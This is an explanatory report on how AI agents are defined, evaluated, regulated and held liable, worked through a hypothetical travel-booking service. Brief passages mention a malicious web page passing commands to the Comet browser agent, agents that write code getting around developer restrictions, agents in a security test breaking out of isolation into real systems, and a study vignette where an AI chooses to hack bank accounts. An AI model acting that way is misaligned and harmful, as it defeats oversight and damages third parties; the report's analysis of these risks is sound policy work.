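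A scaffold can also make a model safer. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites work by Rosser and Foerster, who used an automated search to find arrangements of several agents that improved safety by 79.4%. The paper compares six models on largely the same questions, asked directly and through three scaffolds. Each scaffold contains its own internal prompts, so the comparison measures the effect of the whole package rather than any one part. That is enough for a company deciding whether its product is safe to sell, but an engineer trying to fix the product would need to know which part caused the effect.

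Testing a model in conversation can also miss facts that make an action wrong, because they may emerge only after the agent has started work. *AgentBoundary* (2026) addresses this problem by testing four versions of the same task, which vary in how risky the request sounds and whether the action is permitted. In the travel service, the four versions might be as follows.

| Request | The booking is Dana's | The booking is another customer's |
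|---|---|---|
| "Please tidy up this reservation" | Go ahead | Stop |
| "Wipe this reservation completely" | Go ahead | Stop |

An agent that judged by tone would get two of the four wrong. To get all four right, it has to look up the reservation, see whose it is and act on what it finds. A test that ended when the model accepted or refused the request would miss this step. The full test has 4,000 human-checked tasks, and the researchers ran it on 17 combinations of model and harness.

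### Which agents get counted

Definitions also determine which products appear in the statistics on agent safety. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, catalogue 30 products as they stood on 31 December 2025. They decline to offer a new definition of an agent and instead set three groups of criteria:

- **Agency.** A product must meet all four conditions. It shares planning and work with the user at least as a collaborator (level 2 on Feng and colleagues' scale), can reliably make three tool calls on its own, can change things on a computer, and can handle loosely worded instructions.
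- **Impact.** One condition is enough, such as 10,000 searches for the product or a developer worth at least $1 billion.
- **Practicality.** The product must be publicly available, work without programming, and be able to do general-purpose tasks.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines an agent more briefly, as an AI system that can adaptively perform complex tasks, use tools and interact with its environment to pursue goals "with little to no human oversight". This definition has no conditions about popularity, price or general use.

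Both sources count ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code as agents. But the report's examples also include AlphaEvolve, which searches for better algorithms, and OpenScholar, which answers questions from the scientific literature. Neither is on Staufer and colleagues' list of candidates, and both would probably have failed the general-purpose condition, which also excludes coding-only products such as GitHub Copilot.

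Conversely, Staufer and colleagues include Google's Gemini chat assistant, which a strict reader of the report's definition could exclude. Gemini carries out one set of actions and then waits for the user's next message, and a person who reads every result before typing the next request provides a good deal of oversight.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also makes a lack of oversight part of its definition, and adds that an agent can make plans and handle uncertain outcomes. Under either definition, the travel company could argue that its booking system stopped being an agent when the company added a button for Dana to approve each purchase, even though the model, tools and mistakes would be the same. If Dana approves nearly everything, as Claude Code's users do, the risk would have changed little even though the system was no longer called an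 agent. A definition that includes supervised systems and records how much supervision they get avoids this problem.

The best-known findings of the AI Agent Index also depend on its criteria. Its *Further Details* page reports that 13 of the 30 products have "frontier levels" of autonomy and that only four of these disclose any safety evaluation of the agent itself. For 25 of the 30, Staufer and colleagues found no internal safety results. These figures cover widely used general products from large developers. They don't cover specialised booking agents, or the agents that AI companies use internally, which Staufer and colleagues consider even more opaque.

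Even "agent-specific" is a loose category. Claude Code is one of the four products with an agent-specific evaluation, but its sample entry in the Index refers to the system card for the model Opus 4.5, which has a section on the misuse of agents. That section is better than a test of conversation alone, but it isn't obviously a test of Claude Code with the permissions and tools that a particular customer uses.

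The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* calls the indexed products "AI bots". The fare-alert script would fail almost every condition for inclusion in the index, but someone who read only the headline might expect the study to cover automated social media accounts.

### Ceded control and fully autonomous agents

Researchers who want to limit agents also have to decide which property makes them dangerous. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that the danger comes from the control people give up. It divides systems into five levels according to how much of a program's operation the model determines. The examples in the last column apply these levels to the travel service.

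| Level | What the model determines | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Rewording a fare alert |
| Router | Which prepared path the program takes | Sending a question to "baggage" or "visas" |
| Tool call | Which function runs, and with what details | Searching for flights on a date it picks |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next, and whether to continue | Searching, comparing and booking |
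| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Writing a program to book through an unfamiliar website |

The argument has three parts. First, language models make mistakes and behave inconsistently at every level. Second, each step up the table gives those mistakes more ways to cause harm. A wrong answer at the first level is only text, while a wrong choice early in a long task can lead to further wrong choices. Third, the last step removes a safeguard. At the first four levels, developers control which code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting third parties. An agent that writes and runs its own code may get around such restrictions in ways the developers did not anticipate.

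Mitchell and colleagues accept that some benefits, including efficiency and help for people with disabilities, also increase with autonomy. But they find no clear benefit that requires full autonomy, and recommend that developers build only systems that people keep some control over. Supporters of full autonomy hope that it could help explain human intelligence, compensate for human error or lead to AGI. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over AGI too, if anyone builds it.

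Their evidence consists of product descriptions, surveys, case studies and earlier research, sorted by the values at stake, such as privacy and safety. They didn't measure how often agents at each level cause harm, so although there is good reason to expect risk to rise as people give agents more control, the size of the increase is unknown.

The usual reply is that risk also depends on efficacy and environment, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score separately from autonomy. For example, the booking agent described earlier makes ten bad choices in 100 bookings, and customers who must approve each purchase catch eight of them.

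| Spending limit per booking | Approval | Bad bookings that go through | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | Required | 2 | $600 |
| $300 | Not required | 10 | $3,000 |
| $30,000 | Required | 2 | $60,000 |

With the same limit, removing approval makes the possible loss five times as large, as Mitchell and colleagues would predict. But the supervised agent with the high limit could lose twenty times as much as the unsupervised one with the low limit. Their principle therefore can't be used to rank systems that differ in what they can affect, though it holds when everything else stays the same.

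Real products differ in this way. Staufer and colleagues put both HubSpot's Breeze agents and Perplexity's web browser Comet at or near the top of the autonomy scale once they are running. Breeze works mainly inside a company's own databases, which Staufer and colleagues describe as a natural sandbox. Comet reads and acts on the open web, where researchers found that a malicious page could pass commands to it. (Breeze could still damage a company's customer records, so a restricted environment is not a harmless one.)

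Mitchell and colleagues' own historical example also fits the reply. In 1980, computers wrongly reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and people prevented a disaster by checking other warning systems. The computers had only issued a report, and the false alarm was dangerous because people might have launched weapons in response.

However, a limited environment protects people only if its limits work. METR reported that in July 2026, OpenAI agents in a supposedly isolated security test broke into real systems at Hugging Face. Staufer and colleagues found documented isolation for only nine of the 30 products they studied, and they found no documented way to stop four products that can run without supervision.

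The scope of the recommended ban also depends on which of Mitchell and colleagues' descriptions a regulator uses. Their table places any agent that creates and runs new code at the highest level, which would include Claude Code even when a programmer approves each command. Elsewhere they define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude Claude Code if its restrictions work. The second definition is a better basis for a rule because it depends on what the agent can access as well as what it can write. To apply it, a regulator would have to test the restrictions as well as read the product description.

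### What the laws select

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents. It regulates "AI systems", which it defines as machine-based systems that operate with "varying levels of autonomy" and infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The Act's preamble describes autonomy as some independence from human involvement. A chatbot, a booking agent and a learned fare predictor can all meet this definition because it does not require much autonomy. The preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

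The Act also requires human oversight of a high-risk system to suit the system's level of autonomy, risks and context. Autonomy is one of the factors the European Commission considers when it decides whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

Whether a system is high-risk, though, depends mainly on its use. The Act lists areas such as recruitment, credit and education, and also covers safety components of certain products. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if it never contacts anyone and a recruiter reads every ranking, while an agent that books flights without supervision is not on the list. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had come into force, postponing the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

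#### California and China

Other legislators have chosen which systems to regulate by the relationships those systems form with people. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, regulates "companion chatbots", which it defines as AI systems that give adaptive, humanlike responses and can meet a person's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Operators must have a procedure for dealing with users who express suicidal thoughts, and have further duties towards users they know to be minors. The law excludes bots that companies use only for customer service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also has a separate entry for an "AI companion", a system designed to simulate personal relationships, for example to offer emotional support.

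The companion chatbot law covers very different systems from California's earlier bot law, which depends on automated accounts and deception. It covers a companion chatbot because of how people may come to rely on it, even if the chatbot is open about being software, has no tools and pursues no task.

China's rules on humanlike interactive AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that the country's internet regulator published in December 2025 covered services that simulate human personality, thinking and communication and interact with people emotionally. The South China Morning Post reported in July that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable humanlike custom agents as the effective date approached. Those products concerned the regulator because they were humanlike, regardless of whether they could carry out tasks such as booking a flight.

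#### NIST

The definition closest to the engineering sense of "agent" comes from NIST, the American standards agency. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for comments on the security of "AI agent systems". The center described such a system as at least one generative AI model and scaffolding software that gives the model tools to take a range of discretionary actions. It limited its questions to systems that can make lasting changes outside themselves, and left out chatbots that developers have not set up to act.

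The following month, the Center announced an initiative on standards for agents, including their security and their ability to work with other software. The January definition only sets the scope of a consultation, and NIST's standards are generally voluntary. The definition is useful because it includes the scaffold in the system, so a security test based on it would have to cover the tools.

### The travel service under each rule

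Suppose the company serves customers in the EU, California and China, and adds a sixth version of its software to the original five. The new version is a travel companion called Sam that remembers Dana's divorce, chats with her in the evenings and says it has missed her, but can't book anything. The table gives the most likely result under each definition, although a court or regulator could disagree about the borderline cases.

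| Version | AI Agent Index | EU AI Act | California's companion law | China's rules | NIST's request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fare-alert script | No | No | No | No | No |
| Question answerer | No | Yes | No | Probably not | No |
| Booking agent | No | Yes | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Learned fare predictor | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Traveller profile | No | Only if software infers it | No | No | No |
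| Sam | No | Yes | Probably | Probably | No |

The AI Agent Index excludes the booking agent because the agent only handles travel, and would do so even if the company were as valuable as Google. This is reasonable for a catalogue of general products, but customers should not take the booking agent's absence to mean that it isn't an agent.

The **EU AI Act** covers the most versions but requires little of the company for any of them, because none of these uses is on the high-risk list. The company must ensure that people know they are dealing with AI when they talk to the question answerer, the booking agent or Sam, unless it is obvious. If the company used the same model to choose which job applicants to interview, it would have to meet the high-risk duties once those duties take effect.

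**Traveller profile.** A form on which Dana ticks "aisle seat" involves no inference, so it isn't an AI system under the Act, but a preference vector learned from her bookings might be. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is more useful here because its definition of profiling applies whether or not anyone calls the software AI. It defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate a person, for instance to predict their preferences or behaviour. That would cover inferring Dana's diet from three vegetarian meals.

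Sam is less capable than the booking agent, but two laws probably apply to Sam and not to the agent. California exempts bots used only for customer service, and evening conversations about a divorce go well beyond that. The company could avoid both laws by removing Sam's memory and personality, even if it also gave Sam a payment tool.

The most worrying gap is that none of these AI-specific definitions depends on how much money a system can spend. Suppose the company raises the booking agent's limit from $300 to $30,000 and stops requiring Dana's approval. The largest possible loss would be much higher, but no entry in the table would change. Contract, consumer and payment law would still constrain the company.

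### Who is responsible when an agent causes harm

If the booking agent causes a loss, a court may have to decide whether Dana, the travel company or the model's developer should pay. *Levels of Autonomy*, a paper on liability with nearly the same title as Feng and colleagues' scale, proposes classifying agents by autonomy to help assign responsibility. It uses Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 as a case study. Under that Act, the person in charge of an authorised self-driving car is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, and a company must take responsibility for that driving.

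Under this approach, Dana would be more responsible as an approver than as an observer. The comparison with cars has a weakness, because a public authority decides whether a car counts as self-driving, while a software company chooses its own agent's level. The travel company could therefore add an approval button mainly to shift the risk to Dana. Only 13.6% of the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused a clearly dangerous command, so a click is poor evidence that she had real control.

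People's intuitions also matter, because legal decisions about causes often rest on common sense. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) tested these intuitions with a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. Just over 50 people read each of three versions and rated the human user and the AI from 0 to 100. The table gives the average ratings.

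| Version of the story | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chooses the goal and the hacking | 62.2 | 82.0 | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| User asks for money; AI chooses the hacking | 79.5 | 50.9 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 78.1 | 48.0 | 73.2 | 49.4 |

The ratings reversed between the first and second versions, then hardly changed. Carro and Lagnado attribute the reversal to autonomy. But the user ordered a crime in the first version and made an innocent request in the second, so the user's intention may explain the reversal just as well. The third version is a better test of autonomy alone. In it, the AI gained the power to set its own goal, and people judged it no more harshly. A liability scheme with five levels of autonomy may therefore make finer distinctions than ordinary people do.

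Swapping the roles showed that people judge humans and AIs by different standards. When an AI asked a person to make money and the person decided to hack accounts, the person was rated above 90 on average as a cause and the AI below 30. A human who gave the same innocent instruction to an AI was rated 50.9. People apparently expect someone who instructs a machine to take more responsibility for the result.

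The ratings also depended on how the story described the system. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado divided the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, participants rated the tool as more of a cause than the language model, at 78.4 against 68.7. The user's rating fell to 25.0, about half its level when the story presented the AI as one system. The ratings came from different groups of participants, but the drop is large. If it carried over to a courtroom, a lawyer could make Dana seem less responsible by explaining the difference between a model and its scaffold.

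Adding a developer who had skipped security tests similarly lowered the user's ratings and left the AI's largely unchanged. All of these results come from British and American participants who read about one fictional crime. They describe people's intuitions, which courts may have good reasons to overrule, for example because an AI system can't pay compensation.

### Governing world models

A world model needs a different kind of scrutiny because it can cause harm without acting or having any authority. In Stanford HAI's *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge* (2026), Fei-Fei Li argues that renderers, simulators and planners need different rules because people rely on them for different things.

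Li's co-author Russell Wald concludes that evaluation should become stricter as a system gets closer to physical action or to decisions that affect safety. A renderer's picture of a new hospital wing doesn't have to show whether the structure is sound if it is only meant to help people imagine the building. A simulator used to test a bridge in high wind has to get the physics right. A planner chooses actions for a vehicle or a robot, so its mistakes can injure people directly.

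Another co-author, the political scientist Amy Zegart, explains that the rules for agents are not enough for world models. Regulators of language models are mainly concerned with content, and regulators of agents with what a system may do and who oversees it. Regulators of world models also have to check whether the simulated environment is valid. Zegart imagines a self-driving car that learns in a simulated city whose roads are less slippery in the rain than real ones. The car learns to drive too fast on wet roads, but it passes its safety test because the test uses the same simulation.

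The travel company would make the same mistake if it trained and tested a booking agent with the fare forecaster that ignored the company's purchases. The agent would learn to buy at the wrong time, but the test would still record a good price. Only real purchases, or a test on data from days when the company bought seats, would reveal the error.

Li says that leading models now get nearly perfect scores on simulated tasks but that their reliability in the real world remains limited. She wants regulators to keep requiring field tests until better measurements exist. Zegart proposes that NIST develop those measurements and that government agencies buy only systems that have passed independent tests and real-world checks. These proposals suit expensive systems for roads or disaster zones better than they suit a fare predictor, which it might be enough to compare with last month's fares.

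Li's three categories are a sensible starting point for such rules, but a regulator couldn't permanently assign each product to one of them, since some products, such as Cosmos 3, do all three jobs. A simulator can also become more dangerous without any change to the model. If the travel company displays its fare forecasts on a website, a bad forecast may cost a few customers some money. If it connects the same predictor to software that buys thousands of seats, it should test the predictor again with those purchases included.
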